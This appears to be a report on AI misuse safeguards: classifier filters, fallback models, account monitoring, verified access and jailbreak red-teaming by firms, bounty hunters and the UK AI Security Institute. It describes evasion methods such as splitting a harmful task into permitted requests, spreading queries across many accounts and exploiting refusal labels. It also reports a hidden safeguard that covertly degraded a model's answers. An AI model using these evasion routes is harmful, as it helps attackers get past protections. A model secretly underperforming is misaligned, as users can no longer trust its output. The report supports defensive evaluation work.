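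Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company deliberately chose a wider margin for the cyber filter because the model was more capable. The filter blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5's, but it still triggered more often than Opus 5's and blocked more defensive programming.

### What an average hides

The launch figure of under 5% of sessions and the block on nearly all biology are compatible, because most people don't ask about biology. If 2% of sessions concern biology and a filter interrupts every one of them, along with 0.1% of the rest, the average is:

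(2% × 100%) + (98% × 0.1%) = 2.1%

A biologist finds the model useless for work, while the developer can truthfully report that about 98% of sessions run without interruption.

Even a low average flag rate can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose a filter flags 0.05% of all requests, researchers who study pathogens send 0.1% of requests, and half of the flags fall on them. Their flagged requests then make up 0.025% of all requests, so the filter flags a quarter of what they send. Anthropic's first classifiers showed a milder version of this pattern with chemistry questions. To know how a filter affects a profession, a developer has to measure that profession's flag rate separately.

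A false-positive rate also depends on what the developer counts as an error. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it also advises against using Fable for professional biology research. The two statements are consistent because blocks on dual-use research don't count as false positives.

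According to the help page, the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a user can trigger a false alarm even without typing anything about biology. For instance, someone summarising a folder of medical papers could lose access to Fable partway through the task.

### Whether more attacks got through

Narrowing a filter doesn't have to let more attacks through, because how much it refuses is separate from how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured both by sending each of 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models five times. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a moderately dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a highly dangerous one.

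They scored the models with Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. A model that refuses 80% of risky prompts and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.75.

Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best *J*, 0.787, while ranking seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts, which suggests that its extra refusals mostly blocked legitimate work. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, so they probably came from a filter around the model rather than the model itself.

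The scores depend on treating the riskiest third of the prompts as ones a model should refuse. That is debatable, since a protein that binds to a toxin may be the start of an antidote. The tests show that a stricter filter can be less accurate, but they date from May 2026, before Fable 5, so they can't show whether the August update weakened protection.

Anthropic's August post doesn't settle it either. The company checked that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate and no red-teaming results for the new version. The new version may be easier to get past. When nearly all biology was blocked, an attacker had to hide that a question was about biology at all. Now a dangerous question may get through if it looks clinical or educational. Better training could make up for this, but the published evidence doesn't show whether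 it did.

There is more evidence for cybersecurity. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that the filters caught essentially all of the harmful examples in Anthropic's test set, and that the model withstood an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had. The second result is more informative, because a test on which a filter gets a perfect score can't reveal a small decline. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on tasks that required a working exploit, and never completed one with Fable 5.1 alone.

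The testers reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, they had split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Changing the threshold does little to prevent this, because the filter is correctly applying its rules to each request. To prevent it, Anthropic would have to block more legitimate security work or look for patterns across requests. The evidence suggests that loosening the cyber filter didn't make it much easier to beat, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

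### What users lose and what an early release gains

People whose ordinary work resembles an attacker's have the most reason to complain about false alarms. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes asking several models how a soap-like compound helps remove human DNA from patient samples so that sequencing can pick out the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four models with downloadable weights. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the best answers from two of those four models at 85% and the answer from Opus 5 at 75%.

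This was one question with one human grader, so it can't show how often such refusals happen. But Constantinides also found the filters inconsistent. Within one week, Opus refused to explain a basic term from DNA analysis but discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Unpredictable blocks are especially disruptive when a model is running a long task, because a refusal at one step can stop every later step that depends on it.

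These interventions can also hurt Anthropic's business. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to narrow its filters, which makes independent measurement of missed attacks more important.

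Anthropic defends the broad launch filter by arguing that building a more precise one first would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. The first narrower filter arrived 59 days after launch, which supports that estimate. Compared with a delay, biologists lost little, since they wouldn't have had Fable 5 either way and could still use an Opus model, and everyone else got the new model sooner. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable anywhere else. If so, a single missed attack could do far more harm than blocking many homework questions.

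The argument is much weaker when the block lasts longer than the delay it was meant to avoid. In November 2026, five months after the first launch, Fable 5.2 still had strong biology restrictions for general users, though Anthropic had expanded a separate programme for verified professionals. The argument also doesn't cover Opus 5.5, which refused a question that its predecessor had answered. The filter kept the researchers from getting Claude's answer to that question, but it would hardly have slowed an attacker, who could have got a better answer from a downloadable model for five cents.

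## What happens after a filter fires

A flag only marks an exchange as suspicious, and the developer must then decide how to respond. Most flags are mistakes at the thresholds developers use, so the usual response has to be tolerable to an innocent user. Warnings, limits, suspensions and referrals need more evidence than refusals, cut-offs and fallbacks, because they affect the account's owner rather than just one answer or conversation.

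| Response | What the user sees | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A message declining the request, sometimes with a reason | This wording failed |
| Stop midway | An answer that breaks off | Roughly where the answer became unacceptable, plus the text before the cut |
| Fall back to a weaker model | An answer from another model, usually with a notice | The same as from a refusal, if there is a notice |
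| Warn | A message about the account's activity | The developer is looking at more than single requests |
| Slow or limit | Fewer requests per hour, or the loss of some features | Little at first, because ordinary usage limits look similar |
| Suspend | No access | The account is lost, but not always which request was to blame |
| Refer to investigators | Usually nothing | Usually nothing until the investigators act |

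According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, a program that sends Claude a blocked request gets back a normal response with a label for the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The label helps an honest developer work out what went wrong, but an attacker can also use it to identify which filter to get past.

Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* explains that filters can stop an answer partway on every Claude model since Claude 4. The company advises developers to throw away the unfinished text, but an attacker will keep it.

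Anthropic also charges for some refusals. If a filter blocks a request before any answer appears, the customer still pays for the tokens in the prompt when the request concerns biology, the development of competing AI models or Claude's private reasoning. Anthropic does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at this stage, and it limits the charge to categories in which it measures few false positives, so that few customers pay for the filter's mistakes. All refused requests count towards the account's rate limit, so a program that tries thousands of variations uses up its allowance.

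If the developer suspends an account seconds after a flag, the attacker knows which request caused the suspension. Waiting a few days and suspending several accounts together hides the cause, but leaves all of the accounts active until then.

### How fallback works in Claude Fable

When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 or its successors in one of Anthropic's apps, the app reruns the request on an Opus model. It notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. As of November 2026, requests about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced language models go to Opus 5, while those about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. Blocked attempts to extract the model's reasoning are not rerun on another model.

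The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the filters check the whole conversation and the flagged message is still in it. Anthropic suggests editing that message first. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, whose flagged requests go to a less capable model.

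Businesses that use Claude through the API have to set up fallback to a second model themselves. If they do, and a filter stops an answer while it is streaming, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen. If the answer isn't streaming, the fallback model starts over. For about an hour after that, Anthropic tries to send later requests in the conversation straight to the fallback model, which saves paying for an attempt that would probably fail again.

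Fallback makes false positives much less harmful. A student whose homework question is blocked still gets a good answer from Opus, so Anthropic can set a lower threshold than it could if every flag meant a refusal. An attacker gains little from the weaker model's answer if anyone could have asked that model directly and its own filters still apply, as is the case with the Opus models. Fallback is less suitable when the weaker model could also do serious harm, and less useful to people who need the stronger model's abilities, such as the biologists whose work Fable's filters still block.

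### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Fable 5 originally had one safeguard that didn't notify users when it fired. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed it. When a user asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable still answered but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

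The backlash began within hours of the release on 9 June 2026. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Some critics objected more to the restriction itself than to the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

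Anthropic backed down almost at once and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about AI development would now fall back visibly, like those about biology and hacking. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard: users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

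In its full statement of 11 June, reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company also predicted that a visible safeguard would be easier to work around, and that keeping it robust would "unfortunately mean more false positives" while the classifiers improved. A spokesperson told Goldman much the same.

The case for secretly weakening an answer instead of visibly blocking the request is sound as far as it goes. An attacker who sees a block knows to reword the request, while one who gets a mediocre answer has to work out whether it was deliberately weakened or the model just isn't very good at the task. A developer who blocks visibly gives up that secrecy and has to compensate by blocking more of the nearby wordings, including harmless ones.

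But hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. A researcher whose harmless request triggers it may build on a bad answer and will have no reason to report a false positive, so the developer loses reports it would use to correct the filter. Outside testers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the safeguard. Users also couldn't check the claim of very few false positives. Anthropic's later figures for the visible version are more reassuring. By September, the company counted AI development among the categories with few false positives, so any increase in them after the change apparently didn't last, at least by Anthropic's own measurements.

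### What a block can give away

Even a correct, visible block reveals something about the material that triggered it. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, an October 2026 post from the security company CrowdStrike, calls one use of this information "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". A guardrail meant to keep a model from helping attackers can point defenders to a problem they can act on.

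Suppose a company has a model review 500 files of its own code, and 5 of them contain a serious flaw. With invented rates, the filter interrupts the review of 60% of the flawed files and 2% of the others:

flawed files blocked = 5 × 60% = 3

sound files blocked = 495 × 2% ≈ 10

About 3 of the 13 blocked files (23%) have a serious flaw, compared with 1% of all the files. The company's engineers should therefore read those 13 first, even though the model's output doesn't describe the flaws. An outsider with a copy of the code could also use the blocks to choose which files to read first. Hiding the blocks would remove this clue but bring back the problems of hidden safeguards. A more accurate filter would make the clue stronger.

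### Why one exchange is not enough

A filter that evaluates each exchange separately treats an attacker's thousandth attempt like the first. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work, where each failure on its own looks like any other refusal. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, showed that automated attacks could beat leading filters from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they needed about 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively and raised many flags.

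The accounts in that study were exempt from bans. The repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. Davies and colleagues conclude that developers need to monitor queries in batches as well as individually.

The simplest form of batch monitoring is to count flags. Imagine an honest user who sends 50 requests a day to a service whose filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. In 30 days, the user can expect:

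50 × 30 × 0.0005 = 0.75 flags

If the mistakes are random, about one such user in 900 will get five or more flags in that time, or over 1,000 people on a service with a million users. Fewer than one in 100 million will get ten or more, so a limit of ten would almost never catch an ordinary user by chance.

If an attacker needs 660,000 queries and the filter flags only 1% of them, that makes 6,600 flags. To stay below ten flags on every account, the attacker would need more than 730 accounts. If those accounts share 20 payment cards and the developer counts flags by card, each card will have about 330. Developers can also group accounts by network address, sign-up time or prompt wording.

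An attacker can also spread the same work over twelve months, which cuts the number of accounts needed to about 60 if the developer counts only flags from the latest 30 days. But a slower attack gives the developer more time to update the filter, which can undo the attacker's progress. The calculation also assumes that the filter wrongly flags users at random, when it actually flags some people, such as virologists, more often than others. A high count is therefore a good reason to have a person review the account, not to close it automatically.

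### One task in many conversations

Counting flags doesn't help if none of the requests raises one, as when Fable 5.1's outside testers split a task into requests that were each permitted. To catch this, the developer has to consider what the requests would accomplish together.

An account might ask in one conversation which of a company's computers are connected to the internet, in another about flaws in a particular version of some software, and in a third for help sorting a large batch of internal documents. A security consultant might make all three requests, but they are more suspicious if the company runs that software and the documents belong to it. A monitoring system can look for such links by summarising each conversation, as Anthropic does, and then comparing the summaries for shared targets, materials or code. Anthropic reports that espionage and data extortion campaigns become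 visible only when its classifiers can examine many requests together.

The companies publish some of what they find, including the biology accounts that Anthropic blocked and the state-sponsored hackers that OpenAI banned. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a post from autumn 2026, describes "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the preceding months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which involved agents acting destructively without a person directing them. These reports show that account monitoring catches real cases, but not what share it catches, because nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed.

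### New accounts and shared accounts

A banned user who can get another phone number and payment card can open a new account with a clean record, so the effect of a ban depends on how hard it is to sign up. Strict identity checks would make new accounts harder to get, but would also burden every honest customer and shut out people without the right documents.

Shared accounts cause the opposite problem. A business may serve thousands of its own customers through one account, and one of them may be an attacker. The model's developer sees only a single large account with a few flags. Suspending it would cut off every customer, so the developer needs the business either to pass on an identifier for each user or to find the attacker itself.

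Attackers can also steal access to accounts, and Anthropic has found cases in which they used its business customers' credentials. Such an account may have a long, clean history, and the customer may have passed every check at signup. The best evidence of theft is a change in how the account is used, which the developer can notice only if it has kept a record of normal use.

### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

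Comparing conversations requires storing them. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which Anthropic didn't store their prompts and answers after processing them. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering such contracts for that model and others it judged similarly capable, and began keeping all traffic to those models for 30 days. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

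By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored business conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes most of the data after 30 days. It can keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*. A false positive can therefore also reduce a user's privacy. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the policy, according to the same article.

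Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties about who may see their records, and many found the policy hard to accept. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers who choose the full arrangement keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of cyber or biological misuse and stolen credentials. They send flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

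Anthropic describes this as "complete privacy" in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's staff don't read the conversations, but its software still examines them. The arrangement should work well against an outsider with a stolen password, since the customer wants to stop the intruder and knows its employees' habits. It offers less protection if the customer, or the person who receives the flags, is misusing the model. A campaign that uses several companies' accounts may also be harder to recognise when each company sees only its own flags.

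Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for their own internal business with zero retention. Anthropic's help page *Covered Models* says that the live filters still apply to this traffic and that Anthropic can withdraw the option. But live filters can't make up for the missing history, as Anthropic argued when it introduced the 30-day rule. The company is accepting a temporary gap in monitoring for customers whose identity it knows, which is less risky than the same gap for anonymous users.

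### Verified access for professionals

Professionals whose legitimate work looks like an attack can state their job in the prompt, but anyone else can make the same claim. With verified access, the developer checks the claim outside the conversation and then relaxes particular safeguards for that account.

Anthropic runs several programmes of this kind. Security staff whose defensive work keeps triggering the filters on Opus can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. The Mythos models, Fable's less guarded counterparts, are open only to approved partners. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters still on. Removing only the filters that block a profession's work limits the damage if the developer approves the wrong person or an attacker takes over the account.

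In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security professionals verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of a team. OpenAI is also stricter with accounts it rates as higher risk. The same question about a software flaw may therefore get a full answer on one account and a refusal on another.

Verification establishes who somebody is, not what they intend. The working scientists in Anthropic's biology case studies might all have passed a check on their qualifications. But verification does give investigators a name, and a professional with a career to lose has more reason to be careful than an anonymous user. It also favours people at large, well-known institutions, who can prove their credentials more easily than an independent researcher or a student.

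Verified accounts need closer monitoring than ordinary ones, since they can get more dangerous help and are more valuable to steal. Anthropic's retention rules are consistent with this. The 30-day minimum covers both Mythos and Fable, but the temporary zero-retention option is only for Fable.

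## Red-teaming by human experts

A developer can't tell from live traffic how many attacks its safeguards miss, so it asks skilled people to attack the safeguards and records what they achieve. Human testing is slower and more expensive than running a stored list of jailbreaks, but people can read a refusal, guess which layer caused it and try something nobody has written down yet. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human testing even for developers with good automated tests, because a developer that uses only machine-generated attacks may tune its system to a small set of known cases.

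### Choosing which attacker to imitate

An expert test starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and where they would need the model's help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists three cyber disasters to prevent: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in to international banking systems. OpenAI expects that serious help with an attack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every step would spend far more time, and the jailbreaks would also make the model worse at the task.

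OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It assumes an attacker would need tailored help at several stages of laboratory work, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer than about a method that keeps working. To prepare for more capable models, OpenAI wrote four scenarios about novel biological threats, shared them with selected outsiders and developed six stand-in tasks for testing. When red-teamers attempted these tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts.

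The threat model determines what counts as a failure. If one fact could make an attack possible, one leaked answer is a failure. If an attack would take months, testers have to show that they can get help from the model repeatedly. A single shocking answer posted online is evidence of a real fault, but not that the model would keep helping.

### Anthropic's protocol

Anthropic's classifier tests imitate an attacker who needs many answers. The company writes eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asks testers for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them. Grading works as follows:

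1. Anthropic puts each question to a model without safeguards, to see how detailed an answer could be.
2. A language model turns those answers into a rubric, which lists the key pieces of information.
3. The tester submits the answers that the guarded model gave.
4. A language model, called several times, checks how many items on the rubric each answer contains.
5. An answer passes if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model's answer.

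Suppose a rubric has 20 items and the unguarded model's answer contains 16 of them. A tester's answer passes if it contains 8 items. If it contains 12, three-quarters of the unguarded score, it is what Anthropic calls a "strong pass". An attack that passes on six of the eight questions is a high-risk vulnerability, and the most serious attacks pass on all eight.

The halfway mark is a judgement about how much help is too much. Two answers that each contain 8 of the 16 items get the same score, even if the first omits the one step that an amateur can't work out and the second omits only what is in any textbook.

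Anthropic gives testers access to the guarded model through its API. Testers of the two cascades received earlier target questions as samples, and seeing the rubrics improved their submissions. Testers must also document how they developed an attack, estimate how long it took to develop, and accept terms on how Anthropic uses their data.

The reward grows with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. For the cascades, Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks, less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and 5% extra for each strong pass. This encourages testers to look for the most dangerous attacks, but it also gives them less reason to stop and report an attack that answers, say, six questions. Some of the fall in high-risk vulnerabilities may therefore reflect the new rewards.

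A test also needs a stopping rule. Anthropic's public challenge ended after a week, while a test before a release usually has to end in time for the launch. Testers can also stop at the first success and record how long it took. Anthropic's bounty campaigns ranged from 198,000 to 695,000 queries, so the company compares vulnerabilities per query instead of raw totals. It counts queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifiers, to exclude people who joined for the free access to Claude. This rule would also exclude a careful attacker whose prompts rarely triggered the filters.

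### Who does the attacking

Company staff know the system best and can see information that outsiders can't. OpenAI says that much of its internal testing of GPT-6 Astra used the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which helped testers understand why an attack had failed. But staff may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the filters.

A bounty programme brings in people with different ideas and pays only for results, so good testers may leave when results become rare. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. Even the full $35,000 reward would have averaged only about $20 an hour across the group, and the actual payment was presumably lower because the vulnerability didn't produce answers to all eight questions. Skilled security researchers can find better-paid work. A long period without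 a discovery may therefore mean that the system is strong, or that the people most likely to break it have stopped trying.

Members of the public outnumber experts, but most have little experience, and only about 1% of participants passed every level of Anthropic's 2025 challenge. A public contest can still reveal an approach that a small professional team would not have considered, and its participants can attack many models under the same rules.

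OpenAI also hires private red-teaming firms, and it uses some of them for successive launches so that they already know its policies and systems. Four firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They could read the reasoning of the model that checks for misuse and see each classifier's decisions in real time. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch.

Government institutes can employ full-time specialists who have no stake in the product's sales. The institutes still depend on the developer for access, and the developer often publishes the results in its own words. The UK AI Security Institute received much the same access to GPT-5.6 as the private firms, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies.

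| Testers | System | What they had | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | GPT-6 Astra | The model's reasoning and internal policies | More jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated |
| Private firms | GPT-6 Astra | Blocking decisions at each stage | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| Bounty hunters | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Anthropic's production filters | Old questions and rubrics, rewards of up to $35,000 | One high-risk vulnerability |
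| The public | Claude in the 2025 challenge | Immediate grading of each answer | Four people passed all levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.6 Sol | The checking model's reasoning, policy wording and classifier decisions | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |

The rows can't rank the safeguards, because the testers had different skills, information and definitions of success.

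### What 1,736 hours can rule out

Testers made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours against the production system that Anthropic described in January 2026. That is about 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that testers sent many of them with scripts. Anthropic estimated the hours from server logs divided into five-minute blocks, so the total probably leaves out time that testers spent planning away from the model.

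Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. The 3/*n* rule for tests without failures also works for hours, if discoveries come at a steady average rate:

3 / 1,736 hours ≈ 1 universal jailbreak per 579 hours

The test therefore does not rule out a true rate of up to about one universal jailbreak per 579 hours of similar effort. One person working full-time would take 14 or 15 weeks to put in those hours, and a team of five would take about three weeks. The skilled attackers described in Anthropic's own policy could easily assemble such a team, though its members would also have to avoid losing their accounts.

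Shorter tests provide much weaker evidence. Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to complete an exploit with Claude Fable 5.1 alone and never succeeded, but that result can't rule out a rate of one success every 25 hours.

These limits also apply only to attackers like the testers. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's earlier cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme did. Cunningham and colleagues don't name these experts, though they thank the UK institute, its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions. A developer that had run only the bounty programme could easily have concluded that attackers couldn't feasibly find a universal jailbreak.

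### How little small counts prove

Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. To see how easily chance could produce that difference, suppose the two systems were equally strong. Each of the 15 vulnerabilities would then have turned up in the exchange classifier's test with a probability equal to that test's share of the queries:

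226,000 / (226,000 + 695,000) = 24.5%

On average, 3.7 of the 15 would have fallen there. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *k*:

P(*k*) = C(15, *k*) × 0.245^*k* × 0.755^(15 − *k*)

C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* vulnerabilities from 15. Adding up the results that favour the exchange classifier at least as much as the real one gives:

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.249

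Two equally strong systems would produce a split this favourable about one time in four. The 95% ranges for the two rates also overlap almost completely, at roughly 10 to 32 vulnerabilities per million queries for the old design and 1 to 32 for the new one.

The three newer systems, which all read the prompt and the answer together, had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no stronger than the original, a split that favourable would arise about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, though it doesn't show which of the three is best, and the questions and rewards changed over the course of testing.

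All these figures assume that the vulnerabilities were independent. If one tester found a weakness and then reported several attacks based on it, 13 vulnerabilities might come from only five or six separate discoveries, and the evidence would be even weaker.

Larger tests could settle the question. To have an 80% chance of showing clearly that one system has half the other's vulnerability rate, a developer would need to find about 70 vulnerabilities across both systems. At rates like Anthropic's, that would take about 2.4 million queries against each system, more than three times as many as in Anthropic's largest campaign. The number of queries needed rises as safeguards improve, because vulnerabilities become rarer.

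### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to build a universal jailbreak, which avoids the need to count rare events. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, a strong jailbreak has to extract forbidden information nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it. By the time of the report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

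Its best-known result compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer biological misuse requests and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

The experts spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, while in the seven hours they had to invent one. The comparison therefore leaves out the time the unknown inventor spent on the public jailbreak. The improvement still matters because the institute expects that a novice with no published attack to copy would need far longer than its experts. But the fortyfold figure comes from one pair of systems and shouldn't be read as a general rate of progress.

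Progress was also limited to certain subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers had put much more work into the biological safeguards, and a filter for biology doesn't stop requests about fraud. The institute adds that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to defend because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. Even within one subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

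The time also varied by developer. Davies put it at about 30 minutes for some recent models and about five hours for others. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies attributed the main improvements to deliberate spending on safeguards.

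### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Cyber safeguards have held up less well in the institute's later tests. Its researchers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute tried to test the final safeguards but could not verify how well they worked, because the version it received had a configuration issue. A red-teaming plan therefore has to include time for a second test after the repairs, on the same configuration that customers will use.

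The institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each set of reports. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding security flaws and developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive hacking. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

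OpenAI also reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. This is compatible with the institute's finding, because a filter can stop far more ordinary misuse and still have a weakness that an expert can find in an afternoon, especially if the expert can see why each attempt failed. Real attackers don't get that information, so the institute's times probably underestimate, by an unknown amount, how long an equally skilled outsider would need.

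### Why hours are a rough measure

Time to first success is easy to understand and relates directly to how much effort an attack would take. But Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric", and there are several reasons to agree.

The most obvious factor is the testers' skill. An expert who has broken five earlier models from the same company starts with a good idea of how its filters work. If the company changed nothing, the sixth test would probably take less time than the first. OpenAI rehires the same firms, which makes its tests harder to pass but also makes it difficult to compare the hours testers need from one launch to the next. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time developers improve their defences. A safeguard that takes a skilled team seven hours to break may therefore be stronger than one that took seven hours the year before.

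An hour of testing is even harder to interpret when the tester uses automated tools. A person typing prompts might make 20 attempts in that time, while an automated attack can make thousands unattended. Its developer may also have spent months building it, and that time isn't counted in the result for any one model. Hours are more informative when the tester also reports the number of queries, the computing used and whether the tools existed beforehand.

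The time it takes to break a system also depends on the number of testers. Suppose one tester would need 300 hours on average, with success equally likely in any hour. If 50 such testers start at once, the first success will come after about six hours on average. The system is no weaker, and the group has still spent about 300 hours in total. A news report of "broken in six hours" could describe either this system or one that a single expert broke in an afternoon.

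Averages over successful attacks are flawed because they ignore the testers who failed. The tester who found the only high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system estimated that it took 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. Anthropic points out that 30 hours is the longest time to a first discovery among its four systems. However, discoveries against the earlier cascade took 33 hours on average, which makes the production system look slightly worse. Neither comparison is very informative because the production system had only one discovery. Total effort per discovery is a better measure because it includes the time spent on failed attempts.

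### The newest models

The four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak counted only if it got the model to do work that OpenAI's policies block and left the model able to do that work well. For cybersecurity, OpenAI judged this with ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Part of the large apparent improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, since Astra also refuses known jailbreaks far more often.

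OpenAI's own red-teamers, who had more inside information, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra doesn't list the UK institute, which had jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol in every round, among the outside testers. The clean result from four firms is encouraging, but a repeat of the institute's test would be better evidence of whether the cyber safeguards have improved.

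OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, three versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to test: one with the full safeguards, one without the biological classifiers, and one without either the classifiers or refusal training for biology. This let SecureBio see what each layer did by itself. The test mostly used prepared questions rather than an open-ended search for jailbreaks, but specialists chose the questions and interpreted the answers.

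SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness found by testing the model with its classifiers off. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. Without the classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had usually refused them in the same test. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. The versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem.

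## Automated attack tests and comparisons between models

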